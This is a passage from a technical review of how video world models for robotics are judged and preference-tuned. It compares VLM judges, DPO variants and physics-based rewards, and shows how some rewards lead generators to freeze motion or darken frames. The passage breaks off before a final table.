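The most direct evidence on VLM judges and reward models comes from Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WorldPhy*, a benchmark of 300 robot tasks. Each task consists of a starting image and an instruction. Four annotators with experience in robotics watched about 2,000 generated videos and marked each one as passing or failing on seven points:

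- Objects and robot arms keep their number and identity.
- Shapes and materials behave as they should.
- Joints stay connected and within their limits.
- Solid things don't pass through each other.
- Objects respond to the robot only through real contact.
- Objects fall, rest and collide properly.
- The video follows the instruction.

More than 12,000 ratings remained after checking and filtering. Chu and colleagues used most of them to train a judge called WorldPhyReward and held back 1,400 to test it against general VLMs. About half of the test ratings were passes, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

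| Judge | Agreement with people, all seven points | Contact | Support and motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPhyReward | 73.7% | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.8% | 59.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.8% | 50.7% | 50.5% |

Each criterion has about 200 ratings, so the figures for contact and support have margins of error of roughly six or seven percentage points. Even so, no judge did well on these two criteria, which matter most for a grasp, and Qwen3.6 did no better than chance on them. Training on thousands of human ratings made WorldPhyReward good at detecting broken joints and objects passing through each other, but no better than Gemini at judging contact, where errors are often small and brief.

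Reward models built for general video matched human judgments of physical accuracy much less closely than WorldPhyReward did. Chu and colleagues added up each video's human scores on the six physical points and correlated the totals with each model's scores. The correlation was 0.62 for WorldPhyReward, 0.09 for VideoPhy-2's automatic judge, and 0.08 for VideoReward, the scoring model from the VideoAlign paper. NVIDIA used VideoAlign's scores to tune Cosmos-Predict2.5.

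On these videos, VideoReward's score carried almost no information about the errors that experienced people saw. VideoReward was trained to predict votes on motion and visual quality, so it wasn't designed to judge how grippers touch objects. Still, the result weakens the case that raising such a score will also improve the physics in robot videos.

People's own preferences matched physical accuracy much more closely. Chu and colleagues showed annotators 50 pairs of robot videos and asked which video in each pair they preferred. WorldPhyReward's total score correctly predicted the answer for 39 pairs, and VideoReward's for 22. On another 50 pairs, from generators that WorldPhyReward hadn't trained on, WorldPhyReward predicted 38 answers and VideoReward 17. Annotators could also choose neither video, so predicting their answers was harder than guessing between two options. The samples are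 small, but the results suggest that people who compare robot videos do care about physics, and that a general reward model can fail to reflect this.

### Ranking models and scoring single videos

WorldPhy's correlation of 0.08 is for single videos, while the 0.92 and 0.96 reported for PAIBench-G and RBench are for the average scores of whole models. Averaging removes most of a judge's random error, and the tests and judges also differ, so the low figure need not contradict the high ones.

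Suppose that quality varies between models with a variance of 1 and between one model's videos with a variance of 9, and that the judge adds random error with a variance of 30. For single videos, the correlation between the judge's score and true quality is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+9}{1+9+30}} = 0.5.$$

If the judge averages 650 videos per model, the correlation between average score and average quality is

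$$\sqrt{\frac{1+9/650}{1+9/650+30/650}} \approx 0.98.$$

A judge can rank models almost perfectly and still be unreliable at picking the better of two videos. Preference tuning depends on this harder judgment because it compares videos generated from the same starting point. Averaging also doesn't remove systematic errors, such as a bias toward videos with little motion, and the tuned model will learn to exploit them.

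WorldPhy's own ranking benefits from averaging too. WorldPhyReward gave 13 models scores out of 7, and Kling 3.0 came first with 6.60, ahead of MiniMax H3 with 6.56 and Seedance 2.0 with 6.55. Those gaps are too small to mean much, particularly as the judge had trained on videos from MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0. The weaknesses are clearer, since all 13 models had their two lowest scores for contact and for support and motion. The six best models did worst on views from the robot's wrist camera, which many robot policies rely on.

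The benchmarks also rank models differently. On RBench, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 58.4 and the larger version of Wan2.2 scored 50.7. On WorldPhy, Cosmos 3 scored 4.93 and the same Wan2.2 model scored 6.26. NVIDIA rewrites prompts into a format that suits its Cosmos models, which may account for some of the difference.

### Where both kinds of test fail

All these human studies treat people's answers as correct, so they can't count the errors that people miss. Chu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra explain each failure that the annotators marked, and asked the annotators to look again at any it couldn't explain. This catches false alarms better than it catches errors that nobody noticed.

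A viewer could not detect the false pick-up in the missed-grasp example, however carefully they watched. The video could score all seven of WorldPhy's points, while an equally clean video of the real miss would score six because it doesn't follow the instruction. This scoring is reasonable for a benchmark that gives the model an instruction and asks for a video of the task, but it would be wrong for a world model that receives the exact gripper commands and has to predict their result.

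A reference-based test can catch the false pick-up, but its score may barely drop if it measures only general motion. Suppose the generated arm moves exactly like the real one, covering 20,000 pixels, and the lifted fruit adds motion in another 1,000. The spatial overlap is 20,000 divided by 21,000, or 95%. A test for robots therefore has to check whether the fruit ends up in the gripper, and compare that outcome with a recording of a real machine given the same commands. WorldOracle, covered in a later section, compares world models with real robots in this way.

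## What preference tuning does to motion and physics

The clearest test of what tuning does takes one model, tunes it for preference and measures it again. Tuning could make a model's motion less useful to an agent in three ways:

- **Lost motion.** Things that should move stay still, as when a gripper bumps a piece of fruit that doesn't roll.
- **False motion.** Things move, but not as they would in reality, as when the fruit slides into the gripper on its own.
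- **Lost variety.** Every video looks right on its own, but the model keeps showing one outcome where several are possible.

Researchers have measured loss of motion more thoroughly than the other effects of preference tuning. But nearly all of their measurements come from models that receive a text prompt or a first image, not exact gripper commands.

### Why calm clips win votes

Raters often pick the clip with less motion because it has fewer visible flaws, so their votes can count against motion even if they don't dislike it.

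Raters who enjoy movement can still favor calm clips when they cast a single vote between two long clips. Suppose a lively clip has a 20% chance of a visible flaw in each second and a calm clip has a 2% chance. If only one clip is flawless, raters pick it; otherwise, they pick the lively one. Over five seconds, the lively clip stays flawless 33% of the time and the calm one 90%. The calm clip is therefore the only flawless one, and wins, in $0.90 \times 0.67$, or about 61%, of pairs. If the same raters compared one-second clips, the calm clip would win only about 20% of pairs.

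*Frozen by the Mean* (2026) supports this explanation. It got more motion out of three existing video models by changing how they generate videos, without retraining them, then had ten people compare 40 pairs. The livelier versions won 67% to 78% of the votes for overall preference, depending on the model. People were less sure that the motion looked more natural, and only one model's lead there was clearly better than chance. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people like movement when it doesn't bring obvious flaws. If so, the bias toward calm clips should weaken as models get better at lively scenes.

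### How much motion plain DPO removes

Wu and colleagues measured the loss of motion in a text-to-video model. They first fine-tuned it on about 55,000 real clips, which changed the amount of motion by only about a point. For plain DPO, they generated two five-second videos for each of 30,000 prompts, starting each from independent noise. Annotators chose the better video by prompt fit, visual quality and consistency over time. Removing ties left about 10,000 pairs.

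For DenseDPO, they made motion-matched pairs by mixing a real video $x$ with two different samples of noise:

$$x^{(1)} = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon_1, \qquad x^{(2)} = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon_2 .$$

Early denoising steps settle the overall motion and later ones fill in detail, so a model that starts from a mixture of real video and noise preserves the real video's motion. Both clips in a pair used the same $\eta$, drawn at random between 0.65 and 0.8. When the values differed, the clip that started closer to the real video usually won, and the model seemed to learn statistical traces of $\eta$ instead of what people liked. Annotators then labelled 10,000 of these pairs second by second, which took about as long as giving 30,000 pairs one label each.

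The table shows results on MotionBench (419 prompts about people in action) and VideoJAM-bench (128 prompts with difficult motion). "Moving clips" is the share of clips that VBench, a standard set of automatic video scores, counts as moving. The other scores come from the VisionReward model.

| Measure | Untuned | Plain DPO | DenseDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving clips, MotionBench | 83.7% | 72.6% | 84.7% |
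| Moving clips, VideoJAM-bench | 84.2% | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| Motion score, MotionBench | 0.840 | 0.709 | 0.858 |
| Motion score, VideoJAM-bench | 0.680 | 0.535 | 0.680 |
| Visual quality, VideoJAM-bench | 0.192 | 0.371 | 0.376 |
| Prompt fit, VideoJAM-bench | 0.770 | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| Consistency over time, VideoJAM-bench | 0.354 | 0.636 | 0.632 |

Plain DPO raised the share of nearly still clips on MotionBench from 16% to 27%, while its other scores improved. DenseDPO made almost the same improvements and kept the motion. Preference tuning therefore doesn't have to suppress motion, and much of the loss came from how the preference pairs were built.

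When Wu and colleagues used pairs matched for motion, with one vote per clip, 80.0% of the MotionBench clips moved, but visual quality and prompt fit were lower than with plain DPO. Voting on each second instead recovered both.

The source of the preference labels can also affect motion. Wu and colleagues found that VideoReward, the VideoAlign scoring model, agreed with people on 72% of one-second comparisons but only 60% of five-second ones. GPT o3 agreed with people on 53% of comparisons when it judged whole clips, and on 71% when it judged each second separately and the majority verdict was used. Tuning on its second-by-second labels left the VideoJAM-bench motion score at 0.672, close to the untuned model's 0.680. Tuning on its whole-clip labels lowered the score to 0.621, even though the clips in each pair had matching motion.

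### When DPO worsens both predictions

DPO can also harm a model in a way that has nothing to do with raters' taste. For flow-matching models, practical versions of DPO replace the probability of a video with the model's error in predicting its denoising velocity. Write $e(y)$ for the squared error of the model under training on video $y$, and $e_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for that of the frozen copy. The loss for one pair is

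$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\,(e_{\text{ref}}(y^+) - e(y^+)) - (e_{\text{ref}}(y^-) - e(y^-))\,\big]\Big).$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. If error rises by 0.01 on the preferred video and by 0.03 on the rejected one, the loss falls even though the model now predicts both videos worse.

*Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model that continues a video from a first image. Under plain DPO, both errors rose sharply, and the videos developed a grid-like blur as training went on. Wu and colleagues warn of a related problem with motion-matched pairs: because large parts of both clips are nearly identical to the real video, raising the error on the rejected clip can make the model unlearn real footage.

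Du and colleagues' remedy adds a prediction loss on the preferred video:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reg-DPO}} = \mathcal{L} + r\,e(y^+).$$

The weight $r$ depends on the current strength of the preference gradient, so that both parts keep influencing training. At that level, the videos stayed sharp throughout. Somewhat larger values of $r$ brought the error on preferred videos below that of the frozen copy.

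### Real videos as the preferred examples

In Reg-DPO, the preferred video is always a real recording and the rejected one is the model's own continuation of the same first frame, so nobody has to choose between them. Du and colleagues did this partly to avoid the work of annotation. Their annotators had needed about ten days to label 9,788 pairs of generated videos, and only 10.9% of the pairs had both a clear difference and a good winner.

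Using real videos also changes the distribution that tuning aims for. Let $p$ be the untuned model's distribution and $p_{\text{data}}$ that of the recordings. If one video comes from each, the probability that $a$ is the real one and $b$ the generated one is

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(a)}{p(a)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(b)}{p(b)}\right).$$

Setting this equal to DPO's formula for the chance that $a$ beats $b$ gives the ideal tuned distribution:

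$$q(x) \propto p(x)^{\,1-1/\beta}\; p_{\text{data}}(x)^{\,1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is the distribution of the recordings, unaffected by raters' preference for successful grasps. Suppose a robot picks up the fruit in 60% of recorded attempts, but the untuned model shows success in 75%. Tuning with $\beta = 1$ would bring the model to 60%, and a gentler $\beta = 2$ would bring it to 68%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it would overshoot to 43%, showing too many failures. Real training uses prediction errors instead of exact probabilities, so these figures indicate only the direction of the change. The recordings also have to be representative. Du and colleagues removed static scenes and other clips they considered poor, but a robotics team that removed failed attempts would reintroduce the bias toward success.

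Their motion results complicate the idea that preference tuning causes stillness and training on recordings prevents it. The table gives the share of moving clips in two tests of about 500 clips each.

| Further training of Wan2.1 | Human activities | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 68.2% |
| Prediction loss on real clips | 46.9% | 59.4% |
| DPO, real clip preferred | 56.8% | 68.2% |
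| Reg-DPO | 54.3% | 67.2% |
| DPO, annotators' choices between generated clips | 54.6% | – |

Only ordinary prediction training on real clips clearly reduced motion. DPO on human choices slightly increased it, but the difference was only about a dozen clips. This differs from Wu and colleagues' result, perhaps because a first image limits how much two clips can differ, or because a larger model makes fewer mistakes in scenes with a lot of motion. Because ordinary training alone can reduce motion, a comparison of tuned and untuned models also needs a third model that received the same amount of ordinary training.

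On the human-activity test, evaluators judged the quality of Reg-DPO's videos better than the untuned model's in 308 cases, equal in 76 and worse in 111. So a method that trains a model to produce videos closer to recordings can also make those videos more appealing.

### How a rising reward can freeze a video

Tuning against a reward model can remove far more motion than Wu and colleagues found with DPO. The table shows the progress of a run in which Su and colleagues tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 with a fixed reward model and a prediction loss on real videos.

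| Training step | Reward | Moving clips | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1% | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2% | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8% | 64.2 | 97.6 |

In a test of 72 clips, the number showing motion fell from 49 to 20. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos higher than real ones (0.753 versus 0.554), so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model was steadily improving.

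Subject consistency rose because an object that never moves looks the same in every frame. Su and colleagues treat such gains as a symptom of reward hacking. They saw the same pattern when they kept retraining the reward model but still pushed the generator toward a fixed high score. In one run, the share of moving clips rose to 90% at step 300 and then fell to 19% by step 750. Over the same period, smoothness and beauty scores improved. An average of automatic quality scores can therefore hide that a model is drifting toward still pictures.

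The CORE method pairs each generated video with a preferred real video for the same prompt. The generator gets no further reward once its video scores as high as the real one, and an extra term makes the two videos' internal features more similar. The share of clips with motion rose above 80% with this term but stayed near the untuned model's level without it. The rise was partly due to the generator copying the camera and object motion of the real videos.

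The amount of motion in a world model's video should be compared with the amount in a recording of the same actions. If a robot stops its arm above the table, for example, an accurate model should show an almost still picture. VBench's motion score increases with movement whether or not the movement is correct, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model is better for an agent.

### False motion

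A reward can also encourage movement that looks impressive but is wrong. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that coarse rewards lead to exaggerated motion, over-smoothed motion, or small improvements that hide failures elsewhere in the video. In a video of a grasp, for example, a tuned model could easily draw a smoother arm and a steadier background while the fingers still pass through the fruit.

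Lian and colleagues compared two rewards for tuning HunyuanVideo, an open video model. One was VideoAlign's motion-quality score, and the other was their own reward model, SoliReward, trained on pass-or-fail verdicts about deformed bodies and physical plausibility. Five annotators agreed with each other more often when giving these verdicts (77%) than when choosing the better of two videos (55%). The table shows the tuned models' scores for motion quality and for human fidelity, which measures whether bodies, clothes and identities stay intact.

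| Reward used for tuning | Motion quality | Human fidelity | Clothes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.098 | 0.843 | 0.891 |
| VideoAlign motion quality | 0.161 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| SoliReward | 0.330 | 0.900 | 0.923 |

Tuning on motion quality raised the motion-quality score and overall human fidelity, but made people's clothes less consistent. Lian and colleagues found that the tuned model still produced deformed bodies and events that break physical laws. Tuning on the more specific verdicts reduced these problems and raised the motion-quality score more than tuning on it directly did. This supports the view that better physics can also make a video more appealing, at least when it fixes errors that annotators can see and name.

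They also tested whether their change to the Bradley-Terry loss, which penalises score differences between equally good videos, reduces reward hacking. Reward models trained with and without the change were almost equally accurate on held-out videos, at 78.3% and 77.6%. Yet tuning with the reward model trained on the standard loss gave a motion-quality score of only 0.172 and a human-fidelity score of 0.869. A reward model's accuracy on existing videos doesn't show how well the reward model will guide tuning, because tuning pushes the video model towards the videos that the reward model scores most highly.

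Human fidelity covers only a small part of physics. A video of a person lifting a heavy crate as if it were empty could pass every check on anatomy, clothes and identity. Even the stricter physics judgments came from people who watched the videos without a recording of the true outcome to compare them with, so they couldn't spot a grasp that looked believable but should have missed.

### Lost variety

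By the reweighting formula, tuning should also make less-liked outcomes rarer. In the earlier example, misses fell from 40% of a model's videos to about 8%. Each video could still have excellent physics, so a test that scores videos one at a time would not detect the change.

Su and colleagues report a related narrowing in the range of generated videos. They used the reward model's internal features to measure how far generated videos were from their nearest neighbours, then divided this by the same distance for real videos. The ratio fell from 1.16 before tuning to 0.76 at step 500 and 0.74 at step 1,000. Most of the narrowing had happened by step 500, when image quality was nearly unchanged. But the measurement covers videos from many prompts, so it doesn't show whether the model produced fewer outcomes from the same starting scene.

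Some developers reward variety directly. Li and colleagues describe DPP-GRPO, which scores a set of videos for the same prompt and gives less credit to videos that resemble others in the set. This suits a film-maker who wants several options, but a world model's outcomes should vary as much as real outcomes do, and no more. If a grasp succeeds in 95% of real attempts, a reward for variety could make failures too common in the model's videos. When the commands are exact and the view is clear, there may be only one correct outcome.

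None of these tuning studies measured lost variety directly, by repeating one action many times both in reality and in the world model.

### What happened to physics scores

Few of these studies report physics scores from before and after tuning for general appeal, and the gains they report are small or hard to interpret. CORE tuned Wan2.1 on preference pairs that reflect visual quality and prompt fit, without a specific physics reward. The model's physics score on VBench-2.0, a newer version of VBench, rose from 60.0 to 61.0. Its motion also increased, so the gain probably didn't come from making the videos more still. But one point is a small change, and CORE also pulls the model toward real videos, which could have produced the gain on its own.

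Wu and colleagues don't score physics separately, but their measure of consistency over time includes VisionReward's physics questions. On VideoJAM-bench, DenseDPO raised this consistency score from 0.354 to 0.632 while the amount of motion stayed about the same. This is better evidence of improved physics than plain DPO's similar gain, which might partly reflect reduced motion. However, the score also covers stability and whether objects keep their form, and these could have improved without any change in physics.

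When an automatic judge replaces human voters, tuning can correct only the errors the judge detects. *PhyDetEx* (2025), a paper on detecting impossible events in generated video, tested eleven general vision-language models on 250 physically impossible clips. The best model caught 61.6%, while MiniCPM-V 4.5 caught only 10.4% and accepted 97.6% of the plausible clips. A detector trained on impossible events caught 75.6%, and the paper uses that detector's verdicts to choose the preferred and rejected videos for DPO.

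*PhyDetEx* also shows why physics scores should be read alongside a measure of motion. Its detector passed 66% of the videos from each of two models, the small version of Wan2.1 and the much larger Wan2.2, but gave the small model the higher average score. The paper attributes this to the small model's simpler actions, which leave fewer chances for error. If tuning reduces the motion in a model's videos, its physics score could rise for the same reason, even if the model has learned no physics.

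These studies show that preference tuning can badly reduce motion, that better pairs or a restrained reward can prevent this, and that visible physics sometimes improves. They don't establish whether tuning makes a world model worse at predicting the effects of a robot's actions.

### An experiment that could decide the question

None of the studies reviewed here tunes an action-conditioned world model for appeal and then measures a policy trained inside it. Such an experiment could start with a world model trained on both successful and failed robot attempts. Researchers could first use a physics simulator in place of the real world, because it can easily repeat the same attempt thousands of times, and then confirm the main result on a real robot.

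They would make five versions of the model from the same checkpoint:

- **Untuned.** This version gets no further training.
- **Control.** It gets extra prediction training on recordings, with as much computing power as the tuned versions. Du and colleagues' results show why this is necessary, since such training can reduce motion by itself.
- **Ordinary votes.** People choose between two generated videos of the same commands without knowing the true outcome, and DPO trains on their choices.
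- **Matched outcomes.** People vote only on pairs in which the robot succeeds in both videos or fails in both. This extends DenseDPO's idea from matching motion to matching results.
- **Ordinary votes with recordings.** This version uses the same votes as the third but adds a prediction loss on real attempts.

A new group of people would first compare videos from each version to confirm that tuning had made the videos more appealing. The researchers would then measure each harm separately. For lost motion, they would compare how far objects travel in the generated video and in the recording. For false motion, they would compare the paths of the gripper and the object. For lost variety, they would repeat close-call grasps and compare the success rates.

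Finally, they would train copies of the same starting policy in each version, with the same number of imagined attempts, and test them outside the world model. They would need several training runs per version, because a single policy can turn out well or badly by luck. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, they would need roughly 350 trials per version if the success rates were 60% and 70%, or about 80 trials per version if the rates were 60% and 80%.

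The three views predict different results:

| View | Success shown in the world model | Policy's success outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning distorts physics | Ordinary votes push it above the true rate; matched outcomes don't | Ordinary votes do worse than the control |
| Appeal and physics improve together | Ordinary votes bring it closer to the true rate | Ordinary votes do better than the control |
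| Only usefulness counts | It may be wrong if better actions still rank higher | It follows how well the model ranks actions, whatever its appeal or general accuracy |

Comparing the effects of ordinary votes and votes with matched outcomes would be especially informative. If only ordinary votes harmed the policy, the likely cause would be raters' preference for certain outcomes, and developers could keep tuning for appearance. If both harmed it, the cause would more likely be the tuning method itself or a link between appearance and motion. If neither did, the missed grasp would more likely come from the original training data than from people's preferences.

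## Rewarding physics instead of appeal

DPO and GRPO make a model more likely to produce outputs that are preferred in the training pairs or score highly. If tuning for appeal harms a world model's physics, the reward may be at fault, and developers could keep the same methods but reward physical accuracy instead. Researchers have tried several such rewards. Some measure only physical plausibility, so a false but believable outcome can score as high as the true one. A model may also learn to increase any of these rewards without getting the physics right.

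### Recovering the agent's actions

The cleanest comparison keeps the model and the tuning method fixed and changes only the reward. Ye, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training*, did this with MineWorld and NFD, two world models of the game *Minecraft* that take a player's keyboard and mouse inputs. Their reward comes from an inverse dynamics model, a network that watches a video and infers which action the player took at each step. If the world model has followed its inputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the inferred actions $\hat a_i$ should match them:

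$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

They tuned each model with this reward, with VideoAlign's scores for visual and motion quality, and with a pixel reward for closeness to the real frames. The action score (F1) in the table measures how well the inferred actions match the inputs. Real gameplay scores 0.87, the practical ceiling. Video distance measures how much a set of generated videos differs from real ones, so lower is better.

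| Reward | Action score, MineWorld | Action score, NFD | Video distance, MineWorld | Video distance, NFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 231 | 184 |
| Pixel closeness | 0.71 | 0.77 | 228 | 193 |
| VideoAlign | 0.73 | 0.76 | 219 | 181 |
| Recovered actions | 0.81 | 0.83 | 207 | 180 |

The appeal reward barely changed how well either model followed its inputs, and both models' videos became slightly more like real ones. This counts against the strongest form of the claim that tuning for appeal distorts physics. The choice of reward also matters a lot, since the same tuning method gained 6 to 11 points with a reward that measured something an agent needs. But Ye and colleagues didn't train an agent inside the tuned models or check how often actions succeeded in them.

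The same inverse dynamics model supplied both the reward and the action score, so the tuned models may have partly learned to fit its quirks. The lower video distances suggest that at least some of the gain is real. Human evaluators also preferred the tuned models' videos, though they saw only ten per world model.

The pixel reward led to clear reward hacking. Some of the training recordings were dark, and the tuned models raised their scores by darkening every frame.

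Recovering actions tests whether the agent moves as commanded, but this is only part of predictive accuracy. In *Minecraft*, it also tests for some effects of those actions. When Ye and colleagues edited out the cracks that should appear on a tree trunk as the player strikes it, the network inferred the wrong action. A world model could still increase its reward by exaggerating movements to make them easier to recognise.

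### Real videos as the preferred examples

Another approach keeps DPO but chooses the preference pairs for their physics. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation*, introduced one such method, PhysHPO. The preferred video $y^+$ is always a real one, and each comes with two kinds of generated loser. One, $y_{\text{err}}$, uses the same prompt and is the closest in appearance of three attempts, so it mostly differs in errors such as bad motion. The other, $y_{\text{gap}}$, comes from a prompt with some words hidden, so it leaves out part of the scene. Writing $\rho(y)$ for how much more probable a video has become since tuning began, the loss is

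$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\rho(y^+) - \beta_{\text{err}}\log\rho(y_{\text{err}}) - \beta_{\text{gap}}\log\rho(y_{\text{gap}})\big]\Big).$$

This is the usual DPO loss with a weighted sum in place of the single loser. Chen and colleagues add three narrower comparisons. In the first, the loser is the real video with its first and last frames replaced, which focuses training on how an event begins and ends. The second compares the structure of the motion rather than its appearance, and the third compares what the text describes with what the video shows.

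They selected the real videos from a collection of about 433,000 clips, keeping 21,000 that showed physical events clearly and differed from one another. Plain DPO gave better physics scores on this subset than on the whole collection. However, their filter may suit robots less well. A language model scores each caption for motion, heat and light, and the filter multiplies the three scores. For example, if a clip of a hand lifting a cup scores 9, 2 and 2, and a clip of a candle falling into water scores 5 on each, the products are 36 and 125. The filter then ranks the candle clip far above the cup clip, although the cup clip shows more about grasping.

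PhysHPO produced large gains on PhyGenBench, which has 160 text prompts about physical events. According to figures collected in *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it raised the score of the small model CogVideoX-2B from 0.39 to 0.53. The model's score for mechanics rose from 0.38 to 0.50, and for the behaviour of materials from 0.39 to 0.58.

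Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PhyGDPO*, also use real videos as winners, but start from a comparison with a whole group of $m$ generated videos:

$$P(x^+ \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r(x^+)}}{e^{r(x^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

With one loser, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on the whole group would take $2m+2$ passes through the network at every step, so the method replaces the loss with an upper bound that needs only one pair at a time. A vision-language model sets each pair's weight, which is larger when the loser breaks physical laws more badly. If the vision-language model misjudges a video, the pair gets the wrong weight, but the real video is still treated as the preferred one.

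*PhysCorr* (2025) relies more heavily on an automatic judge, which scores generated videos for physics. Training gives the most weight to pairs with the largest gap in scores, so if the judge badly overrates a video, that pair pushes the model hard in the wrong direction. The paper reports that 25 of 32 VBench scores improved, many by less than 1%, but VBench mostly measures general video quality.

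Using real videos as the preferred examples, as Reg-DPO does, keeps raters' taste for successful actions out of the preference data. But these methods match each real video to a caption rather than to a starting frame and a list of commands. The model learns what real videos of "a hand picks up a cup" look like, which is closer to learning what is plausible than to predicting how one particular attempt will go. It could also lower the loss by imitating features of real footage unrelated to physics, such as camera shake or film grain.

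When the starting frame determines the outcome, researchers can prefer the more accurate video. *PhysMaster* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated objects falling from rest and preferred whichever generated video was closer to the simulated fall. Ordinary training on simulated falls had already halved the error in the object's path, from 0.107 to 0.053, and preference tuning of the video generator then reduced it to 0.049. Most of the improvement therefore came from better training examples rather than from a reward.

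### Measuring motion directly

A program can also measure how objects move in a generated video and turn the measurement into a reward. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PhysRVG*, give a model the first five frames of a recording and compare its continuation with the real one. A tracking program finds the centre $\hat p_t$ of each marked object in the generated frame $t$ and its centre $p_t$ in the real frame. For one object over $T$ frames, the reward is

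$$R = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} w_t\,\|p_t - \hat p_t\|,$$

so it rises as the generated path approaches the true one. The weight $w_t$ is larger around collisions, which the program detects from sudden changes in acceleration. When every frame counted equally, the model learned to produce simple straight-line motion and avoid collisions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning alone improved results on easy cases but worsened them on hard ones. The model rarely produced a good attempt at a hard case, so it had little to learn from. Their method therefore adds the ordinary prediction loss whenever a group of attempts misses the true path by too much.

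On its own benchmark of collisions, pendulums, falls and rolling objects, PhysRVG placed tracked objects an average of 15 pixels from their true positions, compared with 113 for Magi-1, the only other model tested that continues a clip. PhysRVG was trained on the same four kinds of motion, which probably explains part of the gap. It also scored higher for physical commonsense on VideoPhy-2, at 0.44 against 0.38. Its overall VBench score was higher too, at 78.9 against 77.2, so rewarding accurate paths didn't produce unattractive videos.

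This reward measures predictive accuracy, but it needs a recording of every training scene. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, try to replace the recording with a law. Under constant forces, an object's acceleration is constant, so its velocity changes by the same amount in each frame. They estimate the velocity $v_t$ from the movement of pixels and penalise

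$$\| v_{t+1} - 2v_t + v_{t-1} \|^2 .$$

A ball that falls at 1, 2 and then 3 pixels per frame receives no penalty. Neither does a ball that drifts down at a steady 2 pixels per frame, or one that hangs in the air, because zero acceleration is also constant. The formula checks only whether the acceleration is constant, not whether it matches gravity.

Le and colleagues found a more extreme failure, in which objects vanished, leaving no motion to penalise. To prevent this, they also required the video's visual features to match those of a simulated video of the scene, so the method again needs a reference. With both terms, physics scores improved on falls, throws and slides, including at heights and speeds outside the training range.

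The constant-acceleration rule doesn't hold when an object hits something, because the object's acceleration then changes abruptly. It would therefore penalise a correctly generated collision, whereas PhysRVG gives collisions extra weight. The rule covers only free flight, which is the easier part of the problem for a robot that spends its time touching things.

### Asking another model what comes next

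Meta's WMReward needs neither a recording nor a hand-written law. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, score a video by how well V-JEPA 2, the feature predictor described earlier, anticipates it. V-JEPA 2 sees a few frames and predicts the features $\hat z_k$ of the frames that follow. Its encoder then computes the features $z_k$ of the frames that the video generator actually produced. The reward is the average cosine similarity between the two, over a window that slides along the video:

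$$r(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(\hat z_k, z_k).$$

The simplest way to use the score requires no training. The generator makes 16 videos from the same input, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows how this affects Physics-IQ results, and how the results change when the vision-language model Qwen3-VL chooses from 16 videos instead.

| Generator and input | One video | Chosen by Qwen3-VL | Chosen by WMReward |
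|---|---|---|---|
| Magi-1, image | 29.8 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| Wan2.2, image | 38.3 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| Sora 2, image | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.4 |
| Magi-1, clip | 55.2 | 54.4 | 60.3 |

WMReward raised each score by 4 to 7 points, so these generators could already produce more accurate videos than they usually did. The vision-language model barely helped find them, and an older version, Qwen2.5-VL, lowered every generator's score.

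WMReward measures plausibility, because V-JEPA 2 has no access to the true outcome. It improves scores on Physics-IQ, a test of accuracy, probably because the start of each scene nearly determines what follows. Some of the gain may also come from selecting the most predictable video, which makes a generator show the typical outcome more consistently. A test with one recording per scene rewards that consistency even if real outcomes vary.

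People also slightly preferred the videos improved by WMReward, which won 59% of decided votes on physics and 57% on visual quality in Yuan and colleagues' tests of Magi-1 with text prompts. This supports the view that appeal and physics can rise together, in this case by improving physics first.

The method has two practical drawbacks for robots. Yuan and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2 has a limited grasp of weight and friction, which often determine whether an object slips out of a gripper. Choosing from 16 videos also takes 16 times as much computation, and a planner would need that much for every action it considers.

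### When stillness is easy to predict

A video can also be easy to predict because little happens in it. In one Physics-IQ scene, a statue should turn on a rotating base while its shadow moves across the wall. *SPAR* reports that WMReward picked a video in which the statue hardly moved.

SPAR's remedy is to compare each video with frozen copies of itself. It makes two still clips by repeating the video's first and middle frames, then measures V-JEPA 2's prediction error on them in the same way. The basic reward is

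$$B(v) = E_{\text{still}}(v) - E_{\text{video}}(v).$$

Suppose a nearly still video has an error of 0.10 and its frozen copies 0.09, while a moving video has an error of 0.20 and its frozen copies 0.22. WMReward would pick the still video because its error is lower. SPAR would pick the moving one because its reward is 0.02, while the still video's is −0.01. The full method also gives extra weight to the parts of the picture with the largest errors, since contact often covers only a small area.

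The table compares ways of choosing among three videos from the generator MiniMax H3.

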